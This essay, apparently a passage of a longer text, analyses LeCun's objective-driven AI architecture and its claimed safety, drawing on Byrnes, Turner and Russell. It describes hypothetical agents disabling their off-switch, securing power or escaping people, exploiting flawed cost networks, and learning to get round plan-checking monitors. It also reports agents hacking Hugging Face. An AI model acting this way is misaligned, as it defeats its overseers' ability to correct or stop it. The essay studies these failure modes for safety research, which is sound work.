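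Several commenters on Turner's essay argued that mechanisms of this kind do give genes access to learned concepts. One said that older circuits already regulated hunger and fear through the body, and that the newer parts of the brain learn to predict those bodily signals, which ties their concepts to the old goals from the start. Another argued that an innate signal only has to roughly match the intended concept during a critical period, which explains why young birds sometimes imprint on a human or a glider. A third suggested that genes could encode something like a handful of examples and select whichever neuron responds to them most strongly.

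Turner replied that imprinting begins with something the senses can detect, so it doesn't show that genes can specify an abstract concept. He asked what signal could pick out the thought that someone is cheating. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a crude signal can pick out. One commenter proposed testing this by looking for a gene whose only effect detectable without a brain scan is to change how people think about seeking power. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of such a gene.

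If Turner is right, a designer shouldn't expect a formula written before training to find the concept "tree" in the finished model. The designer would instead choose simple rewards and suitable experiences, and let the agent's values develop. This may be less work than it sounds, since a reply in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* estimates that innate human rewards would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, and an adult's learned desires millions or billions. But the resulting values would be stored in learned weights, so the agent would no longer have an explicit objective. Engineers, unlike genes, can also wait until training ends, show the model labelled pictures and fit a readout for the concept. Turner's argument applies to them again once the model learns unsupervised after its release, because they must then write a procedure in advance to find the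 concept in models that don't exist yet.

Byrnes suggests using fixed detectors that read the sensors directly. A heat sensor or a simple face detector doesn't depend on the latent state, so it can keep supplying labels however often the encoder changes. It is hard to decide when the readout should stop learning from those labels. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a danger in each direction. If an agent's desires keep adjusting to a flawed signal, the agent learns to exploit the flaws. If its desires stop adjusting, it has to extend them to new concepts without further correction.

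Byrnes's partial answer is to let the readout learn only in certain situations. On this account, people learn compassion when others are physically present and don't unlearn it when they think about people far away. Similarly, a robot's readout for "someone is in pain" could learn only while a detector registers a person in view, and still score predicted situations the rest of the time. This would keep it from learning that harm doesn't count when no sensor registers it.

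A readout that has stopped learning is still exposed to drift. When a commenter on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* raised this about the gosling, Byrnes doubted there was a direct solution, because after the critical period no independent signal identifies the mother. The predictor could learn from its own confident labels, which might keep it tracking the mother or might gradually lead it to respond to noise. Byrnes also suggested that the mechanism eventually switches off and a different one takes over, such as a wish to be near familiar geese. Engineers could likewise retire a readout once no sensor or person can check it, but they would need another objective ready to replace it.

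## Objective-driven AI and the claim that it is safe by design

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent that would use a single learned world model for everything it does, from standing upright to planning an errand. He later called this approach objective-driven AI, and he says such agents would be safe by design. The 2022 text is a position paper without experiments. More than half of it is about the world model, and the safety claim depends on a few pages about the cost the agent minimizes.

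### The modules

The design has more parts than the planners described so far, but some are familiar under other names. LeCun's perception module is an encoder, and his actor contains a planner.

| Module | What it does | What determines it | In published JEPA planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns observations into a latent state | Training | Yes |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from actions | Training | Yes |
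| Actor | Searches for a cheap plan, or acts from a fast policy | A search method that people choose, and a trained policy | Search only |
| Memory | Stores states and their costs | What the agent encounters | Usually absent |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is | People, permanently | Usually a distance to a goal picture |
| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Training | Rare |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for each task | Training, by an unspecified method | People do this job |

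The total cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum of two kinds of terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

Each $\mathrm{IC}_i$ is an intrinsic cost, a fixed function that measures how bad the state is in itself. LeCun's examples for a robot include overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a nearly empty battery. He also suggests drives to stand up, to explore, to seek human company and to avoid human pain. He writes that learning and outside modification must not change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could otherwise drift.

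Each $\mathrm{TC}_j$ is a trainable cost, and together these terms form the critic. The memory stores every state with its time and its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, training then adjusts the critic to predict, from the state at time $\tau$, the intrinsic cost $\delta$ steps later:

$$\min_{\mathrm{TC}} \; \lVert \mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

For example, if a robot's battery has run flat several times in the garden, the critic can learn that a half-empty battery there is bad, although no intrinsic term refers to gardens. The planner can then search only a few steps ahead and still account for later consequences.

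The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

### Planning and habit

In Mode-2, one of the agent's two ways of acting, the actor plans by model predictive control, using the cost module to score the states that the world model predicts. When the future is uncertain, the world model would predict several outcomes for each plan, and the actor could minimise a combination of the average cost and its variance to avoid risky plans.

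Mode-2 occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan just one task at a time. LeCun's remedy is to turn practised plans into habits. The agent plans as usual and records the best actions $\check a_t$, and training adjusts a policy $A$ to reproduce them:

$$\min_A \; \sum_t D\big(\check a_t,\, A(s_t)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two actions. Afterwards the agent can act in Mode-1, in which the policy chooses an action directly from the current state. Mode-1 is much faster because it doesn't use the world model or the cost to choose the action. Several Mode-1 policies can run at once.

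### From the paper to AMI Labs

The published JEPA planners implement this design's encoder, predictor and search. In the cup task, people acted as the configurator by choosing the intermediate photographs and deciding when to switch between them. Latent safety filters are a kind of working guardrail, but they are separate components, not terms in these planners' cost functions.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to pursue the rest. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company has raised $1.03 billion and says its systems will be controllable and safe. It wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robotics firms, but LeCun gave no definite date for its first world model. In October, *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026)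 still described the company as building world models for industry. Outsiders can't easily judge its progress on the cost module, since AMI Labs is the main example in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article.

LeCun has expressed confidence in public that objective-driven agents would be safe. In an interview summarised by the Chinese-language news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he called large language models inherently unsafe because safety training makes dangerous outputs less likely but can't rule them out. He said an objective-driven agent would simulate many possible action sequences, discard all those that break a safety constraint, and choose the one that comes closest to the goal, so it would be unable by construction to violate its constraints. He granted that the cost might be badly designed and the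 world model inaccurate, but said that engineers could debug and verify such failures.

Forlini asked LeCun about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Later in October, he said at a meeting in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026).

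LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. An agent with an explicit objective would also do exactly what it was asked. If his diagnosis is right, what the request leaves out matters a great deal.

### Does the agent do only what minimises its cost?

LeCun's argument for safety has three premises. The agent does only what minimises its cost, people write the cost, and the cost contains the guardrails. He concludes that the agent can't violate the guardrails.

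The first premise is true of Mode-2 if "cost" means predicted cost. Model exploitation can make the true cost much higher.

In Mode-1 the premise is false, because the policy acts without evaluating the cost. A policy that copies safe plans will probably be safe in situations like those the plans were made for, but it can generalise wrongly, as the maze network did when it went to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose a robot has practised carrying cups across an empty kitchen until it can do so without planning. If a toddler is now sitting on the floor, the policy may take the robot straight ahead, because none of the plans it copied went around a toddler, even though the robot's cost module has a term for collisions. Engineers could fix this by having the world model predict the outcome of every Mode-1 action and checking it against the guardrails, but this would use some of the computation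 that Mode-1 is meant to save.

Other learned modules might also acquire goals of their own. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the 2022 paper, warns that if developers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator could start to learn implicit policies, in which case the world model would do more than predict. Two commenters on the essay disagree about how likely this is, and neither cites an experiment. One argues that training is unlikely to produce another optimiser in a system that already contains one. The other replies that every module may do its own job better by optimising something.

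All the modules in LeCun's design are differentiable, and his paper proposes sending gradients of the cost back through the world model and the perception module, for learning as well as planning. Training can then lower the cost by improving the robot's actions. But if it also adjusts the encoder, it can lower the cost by giving a dirty cup the same latent state as a clean one. Planners such as LeWorldModel avoid this because their encoders are trained only on the prediction loss and a regulariser.

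### Do people write the cost?

People write the intrinsic cost terms, but training produces the critic and the configurator. LeCun says that Mode-2, unlike classical optimal control, uses a learned world model and a learned cost function.

The configurator can make a guardrail ineffective by lowering its weight, without changing its code. Suppose that a guardrail term equals 1 when the robot passes too close to a person, its weight is 50, and a shortcut past someone would reduce the task cost by 20. The robot takes the long way round. If the configurator lowers the weight to 10 for an urgent task, the robot takes the shortcut. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control, and suggests that the configurator should change only the weights. That restriction wouldn't prevent the failure in this example. Fixing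 the guardrails' weights permanently would be safer, and his formula allows it.

The critic has a different weakness, because it learns only from costs that the agent has incurred or predicted. If a robot has never burned anyone and its world model doesn't predict a burn, the critic cannot learn that carrying a hot pan past a child is dangerous.

An intrinsic cost term that takes its input from a battery gauge or a heat sensor keeps its meaning however much the world model learns, but a sensor measures only the present. To score a plan, the term has to use predicted latent states, and readers of the proposal have asked how an immutable function can do so while training keeps changing what those states represent. Freezing the encoder would avoid the problem. Refitting the term's readouts of the latent states would correct it, but would also change the cost that LeCun wants to keep immutable.

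An explicit objective is attractive partly because people can correct it, and the ban on outside modification also gives that up. If the owner of the kitchen robot discovers that it turns dirty cups upside down, someone has to be able to correct the cost function. A ban could stop the agent from changing the cost function and still let authorised people correct it, but the paper doesn't make this distinction.

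### Nobody knows what to write

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that even if engineers solved these problems and people controlled every term in the objective, they still wouldn't know which terms make a capable agent controllable or kind.

Some of the drives LeCun suggests would make an agent harder to control. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decline to recharge it. One that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from hurting it, and a curious one has a reason to escape from people who might give it dull work. These are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that power, resources and survival help an agent achieve almost any goal. Byrnes doubts that removing the three drives would solve the problem, because an agent may need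 curiosity to learn at all, and a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either, because an agent that doesn't care about people may cooperate only while doing so serves its goals.

This argument depends on how far ahead the agent can plan. The cup robot plans only one movement ahead, so it can't consider who will recharge it. A good critic would extend that horizon, since it could learn that being able to recharge without help leads to lower costs later.

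Curiosity conflicts with caution even in a weak robot. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that an agent unsure of an action's outcome should take the action, observe the result and correct its model if it was wrong. But the Jenga robot's safety filter counts an action as a failure if its outcome is too uncertain. A designer who wants both curiosity and caution has to decide where the robot may experiment.

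The drives for human company, praise and joy are supposed to make the agent care about people. LeCun doesn't say how to compute them, so Byrnes works out a possible method. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is happy and whether someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers then freeze the network and install it as an intrinsic cost.

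Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin so that they praise it all day. Truthful answers to all five questions would give this scene an excellent score, so the fault is in the questions. In his other example, the agent notices that the network gives high scores to films of happy people. It starts making such films and finds that certain textures push the score higher than any real scene. This is an error in the network. Freezing the network protects it from drift, but also lets the agent keep exploiting any error it finds.

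The critic is a second learned network that a search can exploit, especially when a capable agent considers plans unlike anything in its experience. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but he expects the obvious penalties to cripple the agent's ability to learn new things and do research, which is much of what people would want it for.

Byrnes acknowledges that the rating scheme is his own guess at what LeCun meant, and LeCun may have something better in mind. The mechanism behind the objection is still well supported, because planners far weaker than Byrnes's imaginary agent already find plans that their models overrate. But experiments with dots and robot arms are not direct evidence for the more extreme outcomes, which require an agent with many more possible actions and a much longer horizon.

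Byrnes accepts that prosocial drives are possible, because most people have them, but says nobody knows how they work. He therefore objects to treating them as one of many details to fill in later. He compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that includes only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people.

### Can the agent violate a guardrail?

In the 2022 formula, the guardrails are terms in a sum, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. The version that LeCun described in the interview with 鉅亨網 removes this loophole by discarding unsafe plans before comparing the rest. Written as an optimisation problem, it is

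$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_t) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\hat s_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

where $\hat s_t$ is a predicted state and each $g_i$ is a guardrail function that is positive when a state is forbidden. If the software enforces the constraints exactly, the agent will never carry out a plan whose predicted states break one. This is a real guarantee, and a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests offers nothing like it.

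But the guarantee covers only predicted states up to the horizon $H$, as evaluated by the functions $g_i$. A robot can still spill hot soup if the world model mispredicts how the pan tilts, or if $g_i$ doesn't detect clear soup on a white floor. Harm can also occur after the plan ends, as with the door on the weak latch. The Skittles filter made spills rarer but didn't prevent them all, and it is a fair example of what a guardrail over a learned model achieves today.

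The designer must also decide what the agent should do when every plan breaks a constraint. If a robot is carrying a hot pan and people step up close on both sides, even standing still may break a rule about keeping its distance from people. The agent then needs a ranking of violations, which brings back the trade-offs that hard constraints were meant to avoid.

So the conclusion holds for the agent's predictions but not for the world. LeCun nearly concedes this when he grants that the cost or the world model may be wrong. People still disagree about how often such errors will occur, how bad they will be, and whether engineers can correct them in time.

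### The case for the design

According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the risk to that of air travel and expects careful engineering and regulation to keep it low. People have good reason to fly even though nobody has proved that aircraft can't crash.

Software can inspect a plan before the agent carries it out. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* proposes checking each plan's predicted states and refusing to execute the plan if any are catastrophic. After an accident, investigators could also find the predicted state that made the action score well under the objective, a record that a policy network doesn't leave.

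But an inspector has to understand the latent states. According to the essay, interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a network represent, should make this possible. A commenter replies that this looks extraordinarily hard, though it would be even harder with other designs. The essay also concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the checks and get around them.

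Engineers can also test the parts separately. They can run a guardrail on thousands of recorded accidents before any robot depends on it, then use the same guardrail for every task. If a robot breaks a vase, they can check whether the model mispredicted the fall or the cost function failed to penalize it. Singh diagnosed failures this way in TwoRoom and traced most of them to the cost function. This supports LeCun's description of such errors as debuggable, at least where a simulator provides the true state.

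An agent can be unsafe even if each of its modules works. The essay predicts that most of the properties that matter for safety will emerge from interactions between the modules and the environment. It compares the agent to a self-driving car, whose components engineers can understand and debug in isolation but whose safety requires massive, continuing tests. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that each additional nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.99% would multiply it by 100. A developer in a hurry might not pay that, so the essay treats coordination between developers as more important for this design than for others.

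The comparison with aircraft also has limits. A planner sometimes searches for the situations that its engineers overlooked, which an aircraft doesn't do. And engineers can learn from accidents only if the accidents are survivable, which is reasonable to assume for a robot that moves cups but dangerous to assume for an agent that runs a power grid.

### A modified architecture

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) replies to Byrnes by adding parts to the design. (H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of LeCun's world model, which plans at several levels of detail.) The main addition is an Altruism Controller, which would record how much the prosocial and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost, depending on the situation and the level of planning.

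For example, saving power might normally matter most when the robot decides how to move its arm, and people's happiness when it plans its day. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on battery charge or resources, the controller would either make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the actor to propose something else. The essay also suggests that tension between selfish and prosocial drives may be useful, because a completely obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

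The controller could catch a robot that starts hoarding batteries. It would do little about Byrnes's heroin example, because the prosocial terms would dominate that plan almost completely. The controller measures which terms are driving the agent, so it relies on those terms being right.

For such cases, the essay proposes further critic components, trained to judge whether a plan reflects sound ethics, science and reasoning. The author admits that people disagree about these subjects, that building the components would be an enormous project, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. The author adds that no other practical approach to alignment is provably safe either. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea how to turn the proposal into code, even if only one person's opinions counted. In response, the author proposed training the agent on the outputs of a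 language model that plays an exemplary actor.

### Fixed objectives and uncertain ones

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun predicts that people will remain the boss of AI systems, even those that do research better than people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that an agent with a fixed objective would accept people's corrections. He argues that any incomplete fixed objective is risky. When an objective includes only some of the things people care about, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values for a small gain on the ones included.

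Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose its cost is 1 if no coffee arrives and 0 if it does, and there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way. Its expected cost is 0.01 if it leaves the switch alone and 0 if it disables the switch first. It therefore disables the switch, although nobody included a term for survival in its cost.

LeCun and Russell argued about instrumental convergence in a Facebook thread in 2019. One commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* reads LeCun as preferring a series of safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly. In the coffee example, a small penalty for touching the switch would stop the robot from disabling it. But the robot could still lock the door to keep people from reaching the switch, and the designer would then need to add another term to the objective.

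Russell's alternative is to make the agent uncertain about the objective and let it learn what people want from their behaviour. Suppose a kitchen robot is considering throwing away an old jar. It gives a 60% probability to the jar being rubbish, in which case throwing it out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40% probability to its being a sourdough starter, in which case the loss is 12. Throwing it out has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot first gives the owner a chance to stop it, the value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because the owner will stop it in the bad case. In general, with $U$ as the unknown value of an action,

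$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U, 0)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

so a robot that trusts the owner's judgement never expects to lose by allowing the owner to stop it. With a fixed cost that classifies the jar as clutter, the robot would see no benefit in asking.

The benefit of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99.9% confidence that the jar is rubbish, asking is worth only 0.012 more than acting, and a small penalty for bothering the owner would outweigh that. If the robot is confident but wrong, it will act when the owner most needs to stop it. The result also assumes that the owner knows what is in the jar.

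An objective-driven agent could adopt Russell's idea by using several candidate cost functions instead of one, and asking a person whenever their evaluations of a plan conflict. Each function would still take the latent state as input, so if the encoder had discarded the difference between a living sourdough starter and a jar of old paste, none of the functions could distinguish them.
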